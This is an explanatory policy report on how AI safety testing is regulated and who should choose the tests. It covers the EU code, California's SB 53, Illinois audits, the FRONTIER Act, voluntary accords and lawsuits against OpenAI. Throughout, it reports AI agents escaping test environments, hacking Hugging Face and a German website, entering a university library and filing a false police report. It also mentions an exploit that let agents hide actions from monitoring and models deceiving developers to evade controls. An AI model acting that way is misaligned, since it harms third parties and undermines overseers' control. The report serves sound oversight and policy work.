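| Penalty | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Civil penalties, higher for repeat violations |

### One model released in three places

Suppose the company behind Heron, the imaginary model used earlier, has signed the EU code and earns well over $500 million a year. In March 2028 it releases Heron in the EU, California and Illinois.

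The public can read the company's safety framework and a report on Heron. The report summarises the tests for catastrophic risk and describes how far outsiders took part in them. One document will probably meet the requirements of California and Illinois and provide most of the summary for the EU. After the first Illinois audit, the public can also read whatever version of the results the law requires the company to publish.

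SB 53 requires a summary of the test results, but not the experts' score, the harness, the elicitation, or the other details an outsider would need to judge the results, so publishing those details is mostly the company's choice. The company could write only that its tests "found no significant uplift in biology", without reporting that Heron scored 35% on the virology questions and the experts scored 40%.

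The EU's AI Office receives the detailed report, so its staff can compare the company's conclusion with the scores and read samples of Heron's answers. The emergency agencies in California and Illinois receive summaries of the risks from the company's internal use of Heron. None of the three automatically gets everything the other two have, and California's agency may know less about Heron's tests than the AI Office does.

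No one outside the company has to see the complete test transcripts, records of staff disagreements, or the results of experiments that the framework doesn't mention. The Illinois auditor may come across some of this while checking compliance. The AI Office can demand documents or examine the model, and a state attorney general can issue a subpoena, but both must first suspect a problem.

If the company had kept Heron for its own researchers, the American public would have received no report on it. California and Illinois require public reports only when a company releases a model, and only the emergency agencies would have received a summary. Yet looking only at released models can give a misleading picture, as METR's assessment of Anthropic showed.

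If Heron's agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, Heron would probably have to report it under the EU code. The code treats a serious cybersecurity breach as an incident and requires a first report within five days. California's rule is narrower. It counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. Heron's lawyers could argue that neither provision applies. Illinois modelled much of its law on California's, so the same dispute may arise there.

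### Promises that bind no one in law

Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. They have until the end of the year to hire external auditors and until the end of January for a board committee's review, but missing these deadlines would not break any law. The accord doesn't specify which tests the auditors must examine or give the public a right to see their reports. However, if a company advertised an independent audit that never took place, a state could sue it for misleading customers.

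Testing by the government institutes also depends on companies' consent. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after their release, and the British institute has similar arrangements with leading companies. A company can refuse to hand over a particular model, or hand it over too late for a thorough test. The institutes need no permission, however, to test a model whose weights anyone can download, such as Kimi K3.

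These agreements don't entitle the public to the results, and the American institute has stopped publishing its research. The American framework for testing hacking abilities is also voluntary. If a company says only that a government has tested its model, readers still don't know what the government found or whether it is allowed to tell them.

Companies' safety frameworks began as promises of this kind. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to explain how they would stay below them, and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Some companies missed the deadline. A dozen eventually published frameworks, but the reviews described earlier found most of them thin.

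Legislators then made part of the Seoul promise compulsory. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and they can be fined if they don't. But the standard for what a framework must contain has hardly changed, because companies still set their own thresholds and the law keeps a version of the loose commitment on outside evaluation. Where no such law applies, the framework is still a voluntary promise, and the company can rewrite it.

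### Enforcement

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". SB 53 makes such disputes likely because it legally requires companies to follow their own commitments. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, so the watchdog could not bring the case itself.

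On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) likewise describes two claims. One is that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems. The other is that its unsafe testing harmed the wider community.

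Neither claim depends on a duty to test. Bonta objects to tests that OpenAI did run, alleging that it tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape from. The suit also doesn't chiefly depend on a duty to publish test results, because it alleges that OpenAI's public assurances were untrue, which would be unlawful even if the company had been free to say nothing.

SB 53 could still play some part. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so the state can use a breach of another statute to prove its case. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and if those include the published framework, the same facts could violate SB 53. However, the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the penalty under the Unfair Competition Law, rather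 than SB 53's maximum of $1 million. Bonta may have preferred claims that judges know well to a new statute with a narrow definition of an incident.

The total penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. Misleading statements could lead to much larger penalties, because California courts have counted such violations by the number of people who received the statement.

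The court orders Bonta seeks against OpenAI could matter more than the money. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure its testing environments. If Bonta wins, a judge could impose detailed testing rules that the California legislature never wrote. Those rules would apply only to OpenAI, though, and a judge may know less about isolating AI agents than a specialist regulator would.

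The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) dates the formal investigation to September, two months after the attack. Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of states that also pressed the company for information. A broader duty to report incidents would have given the states at least the basic facts without a dispute.

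OpenAI denies being secretive. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and worked constructively with Bonta's office. OpenAI published a good deal about the Hugging Face attack, including the investigation by METR and Redwood Research. The state's complaint is mainly about the other incidents, for which no comparable report exists. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the dispute.

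Four non-profit groups filed a separate suit in November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites attempts by AI agents to enter a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The suit also relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which private groups can sometimes use, whereas SB 53 leaves enforcement to the state.

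The frontier laws mostly do not cover everyday harms, because a chatbot that encourages one teenager to harm himself does not meet California's definition of a catastrophe. The Associated Press reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over such harms when Bonta filed his case. A court can compensate victims or order changes after the harm occurs, but SB 53 does not give parents a right to see the relevant test results before they let a child use the product.

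### The proposed FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress, would put all four duties into federal law. A group of representatives including Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main requirements as model cards, risk management plans, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, with the heaviest duties on the largest developers.

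The federal bill differs most from the state laws in how it treats verifiers. Illinois requires an auditor. The federal bill would also let the government decide who is qualified to be one, by having a new under secretary of commerce license private organisations to assess how companies manage risk and respond to what they find, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

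Fathom (2026), which supports the bill, explains that companies and verifiers would have to meet the same standard, "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". The bill would not specify a particular test, so verifiers could improve their methods as the science develops. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable. Verifiers would largely decide what counts as "adequate", and the government would learn that their judgement was poor only after something had gone wrong or another evaluator had disagreed.

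Under the bill, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and companies that disobeyed would face civil or criminal penalties. No state law in the table gives an authority that power. That standard is high, and most evidence from safety tests is less definite. For example, METR found that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold. Fathom wants the bill to give the government more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a disaster is close.

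Federal law could also replace the state laws. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the wider legislative package containing the bill would override, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models, and that Congress could renew the override. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". If that happened during 2027, the Illinois audit requirement might never take effect, and the licensed verifiers would have to do the checking instead.

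In mid-September the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought Congress might combine the bill with related ones for a vote in December. House Speaker Mike Johnson had said a few days earlier that AI legislation could not be rushed. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and if the bill has not passed by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

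## Whether outside testing should be compulsory and who should choose the tests

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to accept outside checks and let licensed verifiers choose most of the tests. A legislator could support either provision without the other. For example, a law could require companies to hire evaluators but let the companies choose the tests. Alternatively, officials could choose the tests but leave companies free to refuse them.

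### The argument for compulsion

The argument for compulsory outside testing has four premises:

- Companies gain from favourable results.
- Outsiders find problems that insiders miss.
- Companies can withdraw access that they gave voluntarily.
- The harm could fall on people who never agreed to the risk.

Companies benefit from good test results, which clear a model for release, while bad ones can delay it and send customers to a rival. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, cite an economic argument that firms doing something risky know more about the danger than anyone else, but may spend too little on investigating or reducing it. They may also not disclose what they find. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, OpenAI's agents hijacked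 a German website in spring 2026 and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents, and company officials knew about it for weeks without telling the public.

A company also suffers when its model causes a disaster, which is a reason to trust it to test properly. The Hugging Face attack, for example, delayed OpenAI's research and brought a lawsuit from California. But a company can lose no more than it is worth, so it may skip a test that would be worthwhile for society. Suppose a company worth $100 billion is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. An outside test would catch the fault, but would cost the company $2 billion in fees and lost sales. The test would save the company an expected $1 billion (1% of $100 billion), which is less than it costs. For society, it would prevent an expected $10 billion of damage, five times its cost. The same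 gap can appear whenever the possible damage exceeds what the company could pay. It can also appear with smaller harms if the victims never find out what caused them and so never sue.

There is good evidence that outside testers find problems that companies miss. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They also found a possible way for agents in Codex to get around security restrictions and act with all of their user's permissions. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the American and British government institutes with "concrete improvements in our systems".

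However, there may not be enough good outside testers. If every large developer had to hire one, inexperienced firms might fill the gap, and their certificates could make everyone less careful. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, investors relied on top ratings for securities backed by risky mortgages. Kalkar and colleagues add that the few qualified AI evaluators overlap heavily with the companies' own staff and contractors. The two groups often share friends and ideas about AI risk, so outside testers may have the same blind spots as the people they check.

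A rough calculation suggests that the shortage is manageable if the law covers few companies. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took about two and a half people 11 weeks. At that rate, checking ten developers twice a year would occupy about 11 people full-time, or about 90 if each check covered eight subjects instead of one. The British institute alone has more than 100 technical staff, though a hacking specialist cannot do the work of a biology specialist. False reassurance is harder to prevent. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to a named version and use of a system. They would also let evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company could no longer pass by withholding records.

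Outside tests can also be dangerous. OpenAI has disclosed that its models, with some safeguards reduced, reached the public internet during hacking tests run by outside evaluators, including the UK's AI Security Institute. A law that led to more of these tests would mean models with reduced safeguards running in more places, so it should set rules for containing them. This danger is a weak reason to leave testing to the companies, because their agents have also escaped from tests the companies ran themselves.

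OpenAI's conduct supports the premise about withdrawing access. Altman promised "employee-like access" in September 2026, but by November the company had agreed to much less. The more serious objection is that compulsion could make access worse. Engineers who help an evaluator willingly will point out things it did not ask about, whereas a company under a legal duty may let its lawyers answer and hand over the minimum. Tests written into law also go out of date. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading company's model releases at about two months, so a legislature that needs two years to amend a law would be about twelve models behind.

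These are good reasons not to name particular tests in a statute, but a law can require an outside evaluation of certain risks and leave the choice of tests to someone who can change them quickly. It can also let companies offer more than the minimum. An evaluator with a legal right to see the monitoring logs may still get less cooperation than one the company invited, but it can publish an unwelcome report without worrying about losing access next time.

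Finally, people outside the companies bear some of the risk. A customer who distrusts a chatbot can use another one, but the owner of the German website had no such choice. Compulsory testing can harm outsiders without their consent too. If a test delays a model that would have helped find a new drug, some patients will wait longer for treatment. Testing might also force a small developer to give up.

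The direct cost would be small for the companies that recent laws cover. A moderately deep audit might cost $1 million, by the estimate given earlier, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. Delay could cost much more. A company can reduce the delay by letting evaluators start during training, but the test is meant to delay release if they find a serious fault.

Small developers need an exemption. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, supports one in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). He calls for mandatory national rules that would apply to the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems and exempt start-ups and researchers. He also wants the rules to depend on what models can do. These two aims are compatible as long as only rich companies can build the most dangerous models. If a small company built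 one cheaply, a rule based on capability should cover it, but an exemption based on resources would exclude it.

The argument therefore supports compulsory outside testing of the most capable models for severe harms, but does little to justify it for every AI product. Kalkar and colleagues likewise think much of AI needs no independent verification. They give the example of a model that can screen job applicants and draft emails, and only the screening may need an outside check.

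### The case for self-policing

The Trump administration prefers voluntary measures, and under the White House accord the companies hire their own auditors. CNA reports that the administration, AI companies and experts have promoted outside review as a way to make AI safer without slowing it down.

The best argument for this approach is that it can start and change quickly. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors seven weeks after the accord, while the FRONTIER Act was still in committee four months after its introduction. If the terms of a voluntary assessment work badly, the company and the assessor can rewrite them for the next one, whereas a bad law may last for years.

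Supporters of this approach also distrust the companies' motives for asking for regulation. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that critics close to the White House think the companies want rules that protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. Their suspicion is understandable, because OpenAI had lobbied against some of the California bills it endorsed in September. But an exemption for small developers would remove most of the extra cost. The companies may be more likely to seek rules that are too weak. Kalkar and colleagues cite a draft bill that Anthropic gave to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of catastrophe, such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Such a law would put little burden on Anthropic's rivals, and it would leave Anthropic itself unrestricted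 in all but the most extreme cases.

The main weakness of self-policing is that it only works while companies remain willing. They made their promises while the public was alarmed about the Hugging Face attack, and may lose interest when the public does. American voters seem to want something firmer. In a Quinnipiac University poll cited by Kalkar and colleagues, 86% favoured compulsory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if these slowed AI development. However, people often support safety in general terms and may feel differently about a particular delay or expense.

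Some states have tried to make outside checks more attractive without requiring them. The two California bills described earlier, SB 813 on recognising verifiers and AB 1405 on registering auditors, became law on 9 September 2026. From 2029 only registered auditors may carry out the audits that AB 1405 covers. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) points out that SB 813 still does not oblige developers to hire anyone. Connecticut will approve up to five verification organisations in a pilot programme, and companies that pass their checks can use the result as evidence in civil lawsuits. This reward will attract careful companies that expect to pass, but the companies that most need checking, those with something to hide, can stay away.

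### What control over a test involves

Choosing the questions is only part of controlling a test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) separates authority over a test's design from authority over its infrastructure, meaning the computing power, data, funding and model access it needs. The paper also distinguishes setting a test's rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score it, from contributing tasks under someone else's rules.

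In a 2025 joint exercise of national AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated test data into Kiswahili, and were listed as co-authors on the report. But Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models. Kenya helped write the test but may not have been able to repeat it or decide what the results meant.

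Adan and colleagues also examined 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and found that evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. This is partly true by definition, because the researchers count the ability to run and continue a test as part of independence. But in rich countries too, a law that lets evaluators choose their own tests will achieve little if the company can refuse them the right version of the model or enough computing power.

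### The developer as chooser

A developer knows better than anyone what data its model learned from, which faults appeared during training and which customers will use it, and it can test a new version within hours. If a company has just trained Heron, the imaginary model used earlier, to manage bank accounts, its engineers will know to look for new kinds of theft before anyone else has heard of the feature.

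OpenAI's September list of four areas and seven principles shows what a developer might ask outsiders to examine. OpenAI bases the work on safety claims and safety cases (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test*). A safety claim is a specific statement about a model that evidence can test. A safety case combines such claims into a structured argument that the company is managing the risks of an activity adequately. It must state its assumptions and the remaining risk.

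OpenAI wants assessors to examine its safety cases for training, evaluation, internal use and release. Suppose the company behind Heron claims that the model cannot leave its test environment as long as the environment has no internet connection. An assessor would ask whether the evidence supports the claim and whether staff kept the connection off. OpenAI also wants assessors to check whether its training methods reward deception or cheating, and to test its safeguards. Assessors would try to defeat the protections against hacking and biological misuse, and would test under realistic conditions how agents respond to access controls and isolation. Under the principles, the company may request redactions.

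The list is sensible, but OpenAI decides how much of it is carried out. The initial assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, according to the announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They do not cover whether staff kept to the conditions of a safety case, which was on the September list. A developer that chooses the tests can leave out an awkward subject without openly refusing to test it.

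Few people argue that developers should go on choosing the tests indefinitely. The White House accord leaves much of the choice to them in practice, but Lehane himself complains that the leading companies "largely set their own rules." He wants common testing requirements with democratic accountability.

### The evaluator as chooser

An evaluator that chooses its own tests can check for problems the company did not think of and follow up on surprises. It also learns from one company what to look for at the next. METR argued in October, as Mother Jones reported, that people who evaluate unreleased models should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter also want evaluators to have more freedom.

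But evaluators have their own interests and habits. Many entered the field because they worry about catastrophes, and a group that specialises in scheming will tend to propose tests for scheming. If evaluators alone set the agenda, a subject that none of them finds interesting or has a good method for testing could go untested for years. Evaluators are also unelected. Kalkar and colleagues therefore think that lawmakers, rather than verification organisations, should decide which risks justify government action.

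This objection applies more to choosing what to test than to choosing how to test it. An elected legislature can reasonably decide that chatbots must not endanger children, but it has no special ability to write the prompts that would show whether they do.

### A government agency as chooser

A government can hold classified information, compel companies to cooperate, and answer to voters for its decisions, and it has no product to sell. The British government founded its institute because it believed governments should provide "publicly accountable evaluations of AI systems". The institute's testers were skilled enough to attack OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. For this work, OpenAI gave them in-depth access and made special efforts to support them.

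China's experience shows both how fast officials can act and what can go wrong. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes a Chinese standard for generative AI that turned regulations from 2023 into numerical tests. A developer must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse to answer and another 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set is a clever addition because a developer could otherwise pass by making the model refuse everything.

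The rule is clear and the same for every company. However, a model that answered 25 of the 500 forbidden questions would still pass, even if those were the 25 most dangerous. Developers can also train a model to refuse questions like those in the bank without making it safer in long conversations or when it acts as an agent. Hadfield and Clark write that the standard's effect on the quality and cost of AI systems remains unknown.

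Government testers are also exposed to politics. In October 2023 an American executive order directed the Secretary of Energy to develop tests for AI abilities relevant to nuclear, biological and chemical threats. The next administration rescinded the order in January 2025. An elected government must be able to change policy when voters want it to, but the abilities of AI models do not depend on elections, and a testing programme that stops and starts will lose staff and the ability to compare new models with old ones.

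### Independent verification organisations as choosers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic propose "regulatory markets", which would combine public goals with private methods, to address two problems. The first, which they call the technical deficit, is that governments find it hard to turn laws into technical requirements quickly enough. The second, the democratic deficit, is that if industry writes the requirements instead, private firms decide questions of value that belong to the public.

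They published an early version as *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The system would work as follows:

1. A government decides what outcome it wants, as a number (such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars) or a principle (such as public confidence in road safety).
2. Private regulators, which may be businesses or non-profits, develop their own ways to achieve it and apply for a licence.
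3. The government licenses several of them, after each has shown that its methods achieve the outcome.
4. Every company that the law covers must hire one, but can choose which and can switch.
5. The government keeps checking the results, and suspends or revokes the licences of regulators that fall short.

Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, but not on how well they protect the public, because all of them would have to meet the government's standard to keep their licences. They could therefore try new methods much faster than a ministry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) builds on this idea and predicts that competition between private bodies will help society discover new ways to govern with advanced AI. In 2024, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who had long wanted industry alone to regulate AI, supported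 a market of AI testing companies. Fathom campaigns for a similar system, and the FRONTIER Act would create one for catastrophic risks.

The system depends on the government being able to tell good private regulators from bad ones. It can do this for cars because accidents are common enough to count, but catastrophes caused by AI are not. Suppose two private regulators each oversee five developers. With the careful one, each developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. With the careless one, the chance is 1 in 100. Over ten years each regulator is responsible for 50 developer-years, so the chance that the careless one has a clean record is

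0.99^50 ≈ 0.61, or about 61%.

The careful regulator has about a 95% chance of a clean record. So after a decade the government would probably see two clean records, although one regulator had allowed ten times as much risk. Meanwhile, developers could have moved to the careless regulator because it was cheaper.

Hadfield and Clark suggest that governments could stress-test a private regulator's procedures, for instance by attacking the systems it oversees. An agency could give each verification organisation a model with a hidden fault and see which organisations find it. This would be a much better way to measure their competence than waiting for a disaster, but the agency would need nearly as much technical skill as the organisations it licenses, and a shortage of that skill is one reason to use them. Hadfield and Clark do not claim that regulatory markets would work everywhere. Clark's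 company would be subject to the system, which is a reason to look closely at who chooses the regulator.

Kalkar and colleagues would take that choice away from developers. They favour a compulsory version of the pooled fund described earlier, in which an administrator would assign a verification organisation qualified for the subject. The organisation would produce evidence, and regulators and courts would decide how to act on it. In Hadfield and Clark's version, private regulators could impose requirements and collect fines themselves. Kalkar and colleagues' plan would make it harder for a company to seek out a lenient verifier, but it would also leave less competition to push down costs.

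Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the institutions their plan needs do not exist yet. One body would recognise verification organisations, others would certify individual evaluators or check whether test methods work, and an arbitrator would settle disputes about access. Some members of the group work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they may gain from a larger market for evaluations. The group also complains that American proposals concentrate on catastrophes and on the companies that build models, while most people encounter AI through a school, an employer or a bank.

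### The four choosers compared

The table judges each chooser by the same six criteria. The ratings are inferences from the arguments above, not measurements.

| Criterion | Developer | Outside evaluator | Government agency | Independent verification organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | Best | Good with deep access | Depends on what companies must hand over | Good if the law gives it access |
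| Incentives | Poor, since it gains from a pass | Better, but it may need the company's goodwill | No sales to protect, but may want investment | Poor if developers choose it, better if a fund assigns it |
| Speed | Hours or days | Weeks | Weeks for its own testers, often years for formal rules | Weeks once it has a licence |
| Classified information | Little | Only for staff with clearance | Best | Only for staff with clearance |
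| Public accountability | Weak | Weak | Strongest, if it publishes | Indirect, through the licence |
| Exposure to political pressure | Limited, though it may seek favour | Limited, though donors have views | High | Moderate, since officials can revoke the licence |

No chooser rates best on every criterion, and adding up the ratings would be misleading because the importance of each criterion depends on the test. Access to classified information is essential for a few tests and irrelevant to most. Speed matters much more for a model that its developer already uses internally than for a yearly check of a product that rarely changes.

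### A weapons test and a test of harm to children

Suppose a government wants to know whether Heron could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The company's staff write 40 questions from published textbooks, and Heron answers 36 correctly, which looks alarming. Scientists at a government weapons laboratory then read the questions and find that none covers the steps that usually defeat people trying to build a weapon. They write ten questions about those steps, and Heron answers none correctly. Another model could do badly on the company's questions and well on the laboratory's, and a company that relied on its own questions would then release a dangerous model.

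Neither the company nor an ordinary outside evaluator can write the better test, because the knowledge of which steps are hardest is secret. A government agency should choose this test, and its own staff, or contractors with security clearance, should run it on a copy of Heron at a secure site. The company's engineers can help without seeing the questions, by supplying a version without safeguards and explaining how to draw out the model's full ability.

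The disadvantage is that almost nobody can check the agency. An official could favor the company by choosing easy questions, or punish it by choosing irrelevant ones that make the model look dangerous. Both would be harder if a second team with clearance, perhaps from an allied country, repeated the test. The public could learn which version the agency tested, when, and whether the result crossed a threshold.

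Suppose that Heron also powers a companion chatbot, and a government wants to know whether it harms 14-year-olds. The company sends Heron 200 single messages that mention self-harm, and it replies suitably to all but two, a failure rate of 1%. A team that includes child psychologists and teachers doubts that single messages reveal much, so it simulates 50 friendships that each last three weeks. In nine of them, or 18%, Heron starts to discourage the child from talking to anyone else.

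This work requires people who know how children talk and people whom parents have reason to trust, but no state secrets. An independent verification organisation with expertise in both AI and children is therefore better placed to choose the method than a weapons laboratory or an AI company. Kalkar and colleagues suggest something similar for an AI tutor built on a frontier model. A committee would assign a verification organisation that knows about education, and schools, teachers and parents would each receive results in suitable detail. An organisation approved to test tutors would not automatically be allowed to test hacking.

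Some of the choices depend on values rather than technical knowledge, such as whether the companion chatbot should alert a parent when a 15-year-old mentions self-harm. Alerts would make some children safer, but others would stop confiding in the chatbot, and a few have a parent who is the cause of the trouble. Neither an engineer nor an evaluator has the standing to settle this for everyone. Hadfield and Clark make the same point about discrimination. An international technical standard offers statistical measures of bias in AI systems, but courts and legislatures have long treated discrimination as a question of law and values. For the chatbot, a legislature could decide what protection children should have, and the verification organisation could work out how to test for it.

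California's SB 1119 would require operators of companion chatbots to have independent child-safety audits. OpenAI supports the bill, but the governor had not signed it as of 10 September 2026, according to Diario TI. The operator's records would be important evidence in any such audit, because only they show how real children use the chatbot. The operator should have to provide them in a form that protects the children's identities.

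### A legal minimum with freedom to add tests

A mixed arrangement could give each of the four some of the choice:

1. The legislature names the harms that companies must have tested, and the developers and products that the law covers.
2. A government agency keeps a short list of required tests, revises it at least once a year, and writes the classified ones itself.
3. An independent body assigns a qualified evaluator or verification organisation, which files a plan before it starts.
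4. The evaluator reserves part of its time and budget, perhaps a third, for tests of its own choosing.
5. The developer suggests tests and helps with elicitation, but cannot veto anything. A neutral arbitrator settles disputes about access.

Kalkar and colleagues proposed the arbitrator and the plan filed in advance. They also want the evaluator to record and justify any later changes to the plan. The mixture's main advantage is that one part can keep working when another fails. Evaluators could still test for recent dangers if a new administration neglected the list, and the list would still require them to cover subjects they had lost interest in. People could also compare companies on the required tests, which is impossible when every evaluator runs different tests.

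A company might prepare only for the required tests, so that the legal minimum became the most that anyone did. Reserving time for the evaluator's own tests limits this, because the company does not know in advance what they will be. The company could object that it is then at the mercy of an evaluator who goes on testing until something looks bad. This is a real statistical problem. Suppose Heron is harmless, and an evaluator adds 20 independent tests that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is

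1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

Kalkar and colleagues want reports to separate the results of planned tests from those of later exploration. The evaluator could also repeat any test that gives a surprising result, using fresh questions, before drawing a conclusion. If the first result was a false alarm, the repeat would have only a 5% chance of producing another, whereas a real fault should usually appear again.

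Cost is another difficulty, because the arrangement needs a capable agency as well as evaluators. A legislature could start with the few largest developers and two or three subjects for which good tests already exist, and let the agency add others as methods improve. Meanwhile, evaluators could use their reserved time to try out tests that are not yet reliable enough to require. The agency would then have a record of which tests found real problems before making any of them compulsory.
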